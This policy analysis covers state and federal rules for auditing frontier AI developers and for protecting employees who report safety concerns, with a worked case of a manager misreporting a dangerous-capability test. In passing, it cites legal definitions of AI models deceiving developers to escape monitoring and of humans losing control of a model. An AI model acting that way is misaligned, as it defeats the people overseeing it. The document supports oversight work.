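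Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version in September 2026, along with AB 1405, a bill on registering auditors. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has no liability shield, whereas Ball would have given developers immunity. If someone sues a developer, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the developer can use the audit as an argument in court.

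Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's and New York's laws on frontier developers, neither of which requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The main terms below come from the statutes, including CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

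| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Auditors that apply for designation as "independent verification organizations" | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| **Must developers have an audit?** | No | No | Yes, every year |
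| **What the auditor checks** | The risks of an AI system or model | Internal controls, processes and systems | Compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports |
| **Start** | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| **Who pays** | The assessed company may pay, at market rates | Auditors pay a registration fee, and may accept reasonable payment for audits | The developer pays the auditor and a share of the state's costs |
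| **What is published** | The state's criteria for designation | Details of registered auditors | A summary and a redacted audit report, within 30 days |

California's two laws create separate kinds of status. Designation under SB 813 is voluntary, and the state grants it after judging an auditor's expertise and independence. The state can suspend or end it for reasons such as a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered officials to finish the criteria early, by 1 May 2027.

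AB 1405 requires auditors to register, but registration proves much less. Applicants describe their services in up to 500 words and explain which procedures they follow, but they don't take a test. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the violation. At a hearing on an earlier draft, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. Registration could mislead customers who take it as a mark of quality, but the criteria under SB 813 may supply some of the missing standards before the registry opens.

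Illinois does not license auditors. The developer chooses its own auditor, which must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. The arrangement is much like the system that failed in Gujarat, without the repeated measurements.

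The Illinois revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells little could train a frontier model without an audit. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The fines are low compared with the companies' revenue. A company that skips its audit or breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Even for the smallest company that must have an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity or a lost customer would probably cost that company more than the fine.

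### An audit in Illinois, from scope to publication

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it finds and limits catastrophic risks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before employees use the model extensively. In 2028, the developer hires an auditor to check whether it has followed this framework and met the Act's other duties on publication and truthful statements.

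The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act, and any other materials it reasonably needs. The company may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and even note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews, so a company might argue that its duty to share "materials" does not include access to staff. Losing that access would be serious, because employees often know why a record looks odd.

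Suppose the auditor compares the test results with the computer logs and finds that engineers used a model for three weeks before anyone had finished the biological tests. A manager explains that the testers were busy with another launch. The auditor must report this departure from the framework, along with the company's explanation and any recommended improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has made senior people responsible for implementing them and given those people enough power. This could help staff who objected to the delay in testing, since an outsider would ask whether anyone had the authority to stop the engineers.

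The audit report lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the information they saw, and the lead auditor signs it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general could sue over a missed test.

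The same company could avoid an adverse finding by promising less. The Act requires a framework to explain how the company handles the risks of internal use, but it doesn't require a biological test or set a date for one. If the company dropped its promise, the auditor might find it fully compliant. But the company would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. These dated changes would help researchers run the test for drift that Barkett and colleagues proposed.

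The redactions are another weakness. State officials normally receive the version the company has redacted, so they cannot easily tell whether it has cited security to hide something embarrassing. In its commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology found the same problem and suggested that companies file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator. The blueprint also calls for yearly independent audits.

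A federal law could replace some of these duties. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule requires audits at least as strict. The White House accord, under which six companies are to hire auditors, would probably not qualify because it is voluntary. Congress could also override the state laws entirely, as OpenAI proposes. The Institute warns that doing so before federal standards and qualified assessors exist might leave no working system for a time.

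### California's November proposals

The proposals in California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* would fix several of these weaknesses. State officials published the report on 16 November after consulting outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would set compulsory safety standards and license independent verification organisations to turn them into tests. These organisations would assess large developers continuously, have enough access to the models and give the state unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) explains that the assessments would cover training and development as well as deployment.

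This is much stronger than the Illinois audit, because a company could no longer pass by writing an undemanding framework, and the state would not have to trust the company's redactions. Who would choose and pay the organisations is unresolved. If developers did both, the state would need to repeat some of the tests itself or compare the organisations' results to detect a lenient organisation.

The report also proposes letting officials order an immediate shutdown if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Verification organisations would be an obvious source of such evidence, which would give their findings more authority than those of any current auditor. After each shutdown, the state's Office of Emergency Services would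 investigate and update its safety guidance so that other companies could learn from the failure.

None of this was law in late November. Newsom said then that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Moses notes that California laws usually take effect the following January, and that an urgency clause, which makes a law take effect sooner, needs a two-thirds vote.

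### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust a finding:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one AI system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
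- **AAL-2** requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and covers risks across the whole company. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

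An auditor needs more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Access to the most sensitive material could be limited to a few members of the audit team, working on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

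The Illinois Act does not specify an assurance level. An auditor who insisted on seeing enough material could probably approach AAL-2, since the audit covers the company's conduct as well as its models. An auditor who mostly read documents the company had prepared might also satisfy the Act, and would be cheaper. If published reports had to state their level, readers could tell which kind of audit had been done.

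Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that each finding should come with its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as safety culture, with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a major release or incident. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois suits the slow-moving matters but would be a poor guide to a model the company has retrained since.

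They call the supply of auditors one of the most urgent problems and want it to grow quickly without losing quality. The Institute for Security and Technology also wrote in June that certified assessors for frontier AI did not yet exist. Both are informed judgements, but neither gives the size of the shortage. Until California publishes its criteria, there is no official definition of a qualified auditor on which to base a count.

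Some of the people making this case stand to gain from it, because a law requiring audits would bring their organizations work and influence. Brundage's institute promotes frontier auditing, and his co-authors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. But they also know better than most how many people can do these audits, and several of their proposals, such as an inspector of auditors, would make their own work harder.

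### A government team for five companies

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to audit, a government team might work faster and more independently than a private market built from scratch. A market needs accreditation, contracts, insurance and enough customers to support several firms, whereas a government team needs a budget and staff.

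Independence is a strong argument for using a government team instead of private auditors. If the market had only five developers, an auditor with two of them as clients would lose about half its income if one left, whereas a government team has no clients to lose. A government team could also see every developer's records and notice that a failure at one resembled a near miss at another, which would be difficult for private auditors bound by confidentiality to different clients.

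However, a private market would not necessarily need many more experts. Suppose a thorough audit takes eight specialists six months. Five audits a year would then require 20 full-time specialists. Three firms with eight specialists each could do this work with 24 people, but six such firms would employ 48.

The argument from speed is less convincing, because several private groups already work inside developers. The Institute itself says that the US government lacks the model access, methods and talent it would need, and that using its classified knowledge would require clearances and agreements between agencies that do not yet exist in usable form. Understaffing would matter a great deal under OpenAI's blueprint, which lets a developer release its model if the government's evaluators miss their deadline. A federal team would also be under the president's control, which was Gadinis's objection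 to a federal regulator. An auditor required by Illinois law would keep working even if the White House disapproved.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. This division suggests a middle way, in which private auditors do most of the checking and a small public team assigns them to companies, repeats some of their tests and reads their full reports. The team might need only a handful of technical experts, which a state could more plausibly recruit than 20. It would also keep the knowledge gained from all the audits if one of the private firms closed.

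### Whether auditing keeps people in safety work

Yearly audits required by law create steadier jobs than grants do. Someone who leaves a developer because nobody listens could stay in the field as an auditor. Illinois audit reports will also name the people who did the work, so good auditors can build reputations that don't depend on one employer.

The first auditors would have to come from the same small pool as embedded evaluators. Twenty specialists would be only about 5% of the safety staff in the estimate for Mint, but a team that loses its two best testers may lose much of its tacit knowledge. Auditors could recruit fewer of these specialists if accountants and former inspectors from other industries handled questions about records, reporting lines and internal controls.

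Auditors will also take jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law forbids them only to seek or accept such a job while the audit is under way, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating for a job days later. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions, and a year seems reasonable if it helps outsiders believe the reports.

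In California, people who move from a developer to an auditor may not audit work for which they had significant responsibility at their old company until a year after they leave. They may audit its rivals immediately, which keeps their skills in use but adds to developers' worries about trade secrets.

Neither California nor Illinois pays to train new auditors. California's registration fees can cover only the cost of running the registry, and Illinois charges developers only for administering its Act. Either state could require every audit team to include a trainee. Developers would then pay for the trainees through their audit fees.

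## Protections for staff who raise concerns

Auditors and embedded evaluators often need an employee to tell them where to look. An employee who does so may lose her job, her visa and shares worth more than several years' salary. Whistleblower laws often fail to protect her, because they mainly cover reports of lawbreaking, and a frontier developer can do dangerous things that are legal. In most places it could cut a safety test from months to days, or release a model over its own testers' objections, without breaking any rule.

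### From exit agreements to the first laws

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law offered him little protection.

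That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board and outsiders, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

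Some of this has since become policy or law. OpenAI released former employees from the promise. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) told the state's governor that whistleblower protections were a key way to make developers more transparent. California enacted SB 53 that autumn, and its protections took effect in January 2026. The European Union's protections for people who report breaches of its AI Act followed in August. A whistleblower bill has been before Congress since May 2025 but has not passed.

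Disputes over retaliation have continued. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation discourages others from speaking up. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would probably not have helped her, because it covers only catastrophic risks.

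### A worked case: the misreported test

Suppose a safety researcher at a large developer in San Francisco tests whether a new model can help with dangerous virus experiments. It gives useful help on 30 of 100 tasks. The company's published safety report gives the figure as 12, and she discovers that a manager left out every run that used her team's best prompts. The manager may have had a defensible reason, but the researcher believes the report will make readers think the model is much safer than it is.

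#### California

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the published figure may be illegal. A California Assembly committee analysis says the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the manager's reason would matter a great deal if the state took the company to court. It matters less to the researcher's own protection, because under the section that FindLaw reproduces, she needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has broken the law.

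If the figure had appeared only in an internal memo, the company might have broken no law, and the researcher would have to rely on SB 53's protection for people who report a danger. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report a violation, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that involves no violation. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that these incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The researcher almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who noticed the missing runs while maintaining the test software might not.

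The danger must also be specific and substantial, and result from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A wrong number in a memo is not such a danger in itself, so the employee would have to explain how a model wrongly believed to be safe could contribute to one.

A covered employee may report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The law's list leaves out journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, although that office collects incident reports under the same law. California's general whistleblower statute would protect her if she reported a violation to the office, but not if she reported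 a danger that broke no law.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give an employee who uses the channel monthly updates and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the company doesn't have to send the summary to an officer or director whom the employee accuses.

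SB 53's anonymous internal reporting channel is the part of the law most likely to get an expert heard, because reports go past the expert's manager to people who can delay a release. But directors may receive these reports only once a quarter, while a company may finish testing a model in days, so they might not learn about missing test runs until two months after the launch. The anonymity is also weak, because if only five people worked on a test, their manager can probably guess which of them complained.

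If a company fired an employee who had reported a concern, she could sue. She would have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she won, the company would pay her legal fees.

#### The European Union

A colleague in the company's Paris office would have different rights. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If the company had used the figure of 12 to meet one of those duties, the colleague could report it internally or go straight to the authorities.

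The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, trainees, shareholders and suppliers' staff. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it, so it covers some conduct that is dangerous but legal. The company would have seven days to acknowledge an internal report and normally three months to say what it had done in response.

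European law would also allow the colleague to go public, for example by speaking to a newspaper, if the authorities had failed to act in time or if there were good grounds to believe that the public was in imminent danger. These rights depend on the national laws that implement the directive, and would give little protection to the researcher in San Francisco, whose contract is under California law.

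#### Current federal law

No federal statute specifically protects AI employees, but a few older ones might help. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. It might cover a Google employee who reported that a low test figure had misled investors, but a court could easily decide that one test result made no difference to the share price.

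The Sarbanes-Oxley Act shows how narrow definitions can leave whistleblowers unprotected. The senators who wrote its whistleblower provision complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In many of these cases, the employee had worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed parent company. Congress corrected this in 2010.

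Another statute protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees who report wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier developers sell to the government, so this law may already protect staff who report some conduct that is dangerous but legal. No court is known to have applied it to a case involving a frontier model, and few researchers would risk their careers to test whether it applies.

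#### Trade secrets and classified information

The company could also accuse the researcher of taking trade secrets, such as her team's prompts. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That should cover her if she thinks the published report broke SB 53, but it may not if she is reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 stops the company from enforcing a contract to silence her, but the company doesn't need a contract to bring a trade-secrets claim. She would run less risk by describing what happened and letting the attorney general demand the documents.

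Concerns about classified work are harder still to raise. If her tests had used classified information about pathogens, she could share it only with people cleared to receive it, which would normally exclude a state attorney general's staff. She would have to go to an agency's inspector general or one of the congressional intelligence committees. The federal bill would not change this, because it protects only "lawful" acts. As developers do more classified testing with the government, fewer people will be allowed to receive the most serious warnings.

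### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The following month, 22 groups asked the responsible committee to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending in November.

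The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both houses pass it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress. Half of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, so someone could easily reintroduce it.

#### What it would protect

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. They could go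 to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone in the company with the power to act.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies would include her old job, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first, so a company could not use a stricter exit agreement to repeat what OpenAI did in 2024.

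| | California SB 53 | EU law | Current US federal law | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and others | Depends on the employer and the subject | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| **Danger that breaks no law** | Catastrophic risks, for safety staff only | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of an EU rule | Perhaps, at federal contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
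| **Outside recipients** | State attorney general and federal authorities | National and EU authorities | Depends on the statute | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| **Going to the press** | Not protected | Protected in some circumstances | Generally not protected | Not protected |

#### What it would miss

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but list several weaknesses. They worry most about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. The researcher would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. A company could hold one meeting about the missing runs and argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger. Courts have interpreted that standard for three decades in cases about federal employees.

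The bill also covers legal violations only when they break federal law, while most rules on frontier AI are state laws. If the researcher reported the misleading figure as a breach of SB 53, she would have no federal protection unless she could also present it as a danger.

Double back pay may also fall short for staff who are paid largely in shares. Suppose the researcher earns a salary of $400,000 and receives shares worth $1.2 million a year. If the company fires her and she wins her case after a year, double back pay on the salary alone comes to $800,000, half of what she lost. The court might award the shares as other damages, but Gitau and colleagues say the case law on shares that an employee has not yet fully earned is unsettled. They want the bill to mention equity.

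They also want to protect employees' immigration status, since a researcher on a work visa may have to leave the country if she loses her job. They would have courts presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company could show otherwise. In a case like the OpenAI executive's dismissal, which came only weeks after the objections, the company would have had to show that the firing wasn't retaliation.

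#### Contractors and outside evaluators

California lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing it. The federal bill would restore them, but some people who work inside a developer are neither its employees nor its contractors. Evaluators from independent organisations such as METR or Apollo Research often work under an unpaid partnership with the developer. An evaluator who found the missing runs would probably have no protection against the developer, because it doesn't employ her. The developer could refuse to let her back into the building, or end the partnership, and her organisation could lose a year's work.

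Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement with its developer. This seems a necessary addition now that embedded evaluation has begun. In their September letter, the evaluators asked developers to promise the same protection voluntarily, but developers are least likely to keep that promise when an evaluator has just found something embarrassing.

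#### Other bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a wider draft, included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Its sponsors later split the draft into several bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which had not had a hearing as of September.

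The FRONTIER Act could also weaken protections for employees in California. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the act would bar states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If SB 53 lost its requirements in these areas, employees would have fewer state-law violations to report, even if the ban on retaliation survived. One of the act's sponsors has since published a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. The White House also opposed a Utah bill that would have let whistleblowers sue, and the bill died in the state senate.

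Congress could narrow the gap by imposing a "duty of care" on developers, even if the law didn't mention whistleblowers. In September senators were discussing such a duty, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If that became law, an employee who reported a reckless test would be reporting a violation, and ordinary protections would start to apply, though she would still have to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

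### What the companies promise

Some developers had written policies before any law required them. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which gave employees a hotline for anonymous reports. The same month, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also gave staff a way to report anonymously that the company had broken its own safety policy.

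Anthropic's promise covers public criticism, which American law does not protect, but a company can change such a promise whenever it likes. OpenAI's hotline handles many kinds of complaints, so it may receive both warnings about models and disputes about expenses. A good policy would therefore specify who judges technical reports and whether that person answers to anyone responsible for the launch. In the worked case, an employment lawyer could establish that the manager had left out some runs but might not know whether the omission was reasonable.

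No developer is known to publish how many safety concerns its staff raise or how many lead to a change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell a policy that works from a well-written one that nobody trusts. Companies could publish yearly totals without identifying anyone.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

AI has produced too few whistleblowers to study on their own, so *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines people who reported wrongdoing in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They used interviews and news reports to record 58 facts about each case, from the person's age to the form of any retaliation. Where the sources were unclear,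 the paper gives a range, so a retaliation rate of "57–67%" means that 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have.

#### Why they reported and what it cost them

At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. A third bore a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. People describe their own motives generously, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and considered what others in the same position stood to gain. A separate study they cite, of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could earn large rewards, found that the leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

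At least 43% of the whistleblowers hesitated to speak because they feared retaliation, and at least 47% because of social pressure. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. The fear of retaliation was realistic, since employers or others retaliated against 57–67%, most often through harassment. Between 20% and 30% were unjustly dismissed, and four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half, though it helped at least 17%, including Erin Brockovich, who earned $2.5 million from her case over polluted water in California.

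Half of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. This could mean that internal channels rarely work. It may also reflect how the sample was chosen, because a case does not become well known if the company quietly fixes the problem after an internal report. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours well-known cases and includes only people who reported successfully. The sample is also small enough that each person shifts a percentage by more than three points. The study is therefore good evidence of how badly things can go for a whistleblower, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

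The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases, and it typically lasted about three years where its end date was known. Most people first spoke up within a year of discovering it. In AI, even a prompt report can be too late because a company may release and replace a model within a year.

#### The office they recommend

Beri and Baker want the government to set up one whistleblower office for the whole AI industry. It would receive reports, investigate them and reward people whose information led to a penalty. Most of their ten recommendations are about how to attract tips or how to handle them.

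To attract tips, the office would accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, and secure its computers against theft of the names. The law would forbid retaliation and offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. The office would advertise through press releases and compulsory training at AI companies, because the financial regulators' programmes started slowly, possibly for lack of publicity. It could also tell an undecided employee whether she had reasonable cause to believe that a company had broken the rules. In the worked case, that advice could help the researcher more than a right to sue later, because her protection in California depends on having reasonable cause.

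Handling tips mainly requires enough competent staff. Ignoring true reports discourages people from making more, and doubt that anyone would act was already a common reason for silence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics say that only 30 to 50 people sift them, which is about 500 or more tips per person. An AI office would receive far fewer because the industry is much smaller, but each tip could require someone who understands how to test a model, and the office would have to hire from the same small group of specialists as the auditors.

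### Paying for information

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalty their information brings in. Beri and Baker report that the SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In 2024, 47 people received an award. The federal AI bill offers no rewards. However, the Legal 500 notes that people who expose fraud against the government can be rewarded under an older law, the False Claims Act, and that this fraud might include false claims about an AI product the government has bought.

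Beri and Baker recommend a similar percentage for AI, or a higher one, because employees give up unusually lucrative careers. But the size of the award also depends on the size of the penalty. SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million, after lawmakers cut it from $10 million, so an SEC-style award of 10% to 30% would be between $100,000 and $300,000. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million. For a 30% award to match that, the penalty would have to be about $6.7 million.

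Fines tied to revenue would make rewards for whistleblowers worthwhile. Gitau and colleagues propose fining a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. If the same scale applied to safety violations, a company with $5 billion in revenue could face a $50 million fine, and the whistleblower could receive between $5 million and $15 million. Beri and Baker explain that the award must stay smaller than the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, report it and share the difference.

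Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty would not reward warnings about conduct that is dangerous but legal, because such conduct draws no penalty. A legislature could offer fixed payments for warnings that led a developer to fix a serious danger, much as software companies pay people who find security flaws. Officials would then have to estimate the harm from an accident that had not happened, which is harder than calculating a percentage of a penalty.

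#### False reports and leaks

One objection is that the prospect of money encourages false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. Suppose the fine for misreporting a test is $10 million. A company that misreports has a 50% chance of paying it, and an honest company has a 10% chance because of false accusations. Misreporting then adds $4 million to the company's expected costs. If weak investigations raised the honest company's risk to 30%, misreporting would add only $2 million, and companies would have less reason to be honest. This is another reason to employ investigators who understand the tests.

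Economists also worry that financial rewards may lead people who would have reported out of duty to see reporting as a transaction. Beri and Baker say that the experimental evidence conflicts and that rewards probably do more good than harm.

Employees may also copy confidential files to support a claim, and some of the files may reach competitors or foreign governments. Rewarding people for giving information confidentially to an official creates less risk of this than a sale to a newspaper would, and the office could refuse to pay anyone who published what they took. Damage inside the company is more likely, because managers who expect leaks may let fewer people see test results and incident records. That would increase the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe and leave fewer employees able to recognise a problem. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over information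 they shared during an outside collaboration suggests how seriously developers already take the risk of leaks.

### Letters and resignations

Employees can also raise concerns as a group. A company can dismiss one critic and give another reason, but dismissing a whole group at once would look like retaliation. Some members can stay anonymous without the group losing all credibility, as long as others give their names. Some of the 13 signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter signed anonymously.

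Staff can have great power when they act together, because a developer cannot quickly replace them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive, and he returned within days. That dispute was about who ran the company, and many employees had money at stake in the outcome. No safety demand at a frontier developer is known to have drawn support from so large a share of its staff.

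Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors. A letter about a model's danger to the public may also not count as a complaint about working conditions. Employees who asked for more testing time would have a stronger case if they also argued that the deadlines made it impossible to do their own jobs properly.

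A public letter can rarely include the evidence behind it. In the worked case, the researcher and her four teammates could publish a call for honest reporting, but naming the model and the figure of 30 would probably break their confidentiality agreements. Without those details, readers would have to rely on the signatories' reputations. Letters are therefore better suited to changing a rule that affects many people, such as the exit agreements, than to exposing a particular test.

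Resigning in public draws more attention to a single person. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had resigned partly because AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Reuters reported that alarm about AI grew afterwards, while senators were negotiating the duty of care. Several industry leaders called for a slowdown within days of his statement, so it is impossible to tell how much of the alarm he caused.

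The part of his statement that Reuters quoted was about his colleagues' beliefs and did not identify a test or decision for regulators to investigate. When he resigned, Anthropic also lost a researcher who took the danger seriously. A resignation can draw public attention once, but the person who resigns can't object to the next launch from inside the company.

### Staying or leaving

The changes since 2024 have helped departing employees most. Former OpenAI employees can now criticise the company without losing their shares, and the federal bill would let former staff everywhere report to Congress. The changes also help people who stay somewhat, because a manager who knows that an employee could leave and talk has a reason to listen to her first. But when an employee does leave, her team loses what she knows, and the public learns it only in pieces.

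The right to sue is of limited help to someone who wants to keep working. If a researcher won her case after a year, the company would already have released the model she had raised concerns about, and probably its successor. A court might order the company to give her back her job, but it cannot make her colleagues trust her or invite her to the meetings where they decide on a launch. Because the industry is small, she might also fear that other developers would hesitate to hire her.

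Experts would benefit more from rules that let them influence decisions before they are final. SB 53's reports to directors are a start, and would work better if urgent ones reached the board within days. Gitau and colleagues propose also protecting employees who refuse orders they reasonably believe are illegal. The researcher could then decline to put her name to the figure of 12, which might stop the report before publication and avoid an investigation. Licensed safety officers, who would have to sign off on a release, could use the same protection.

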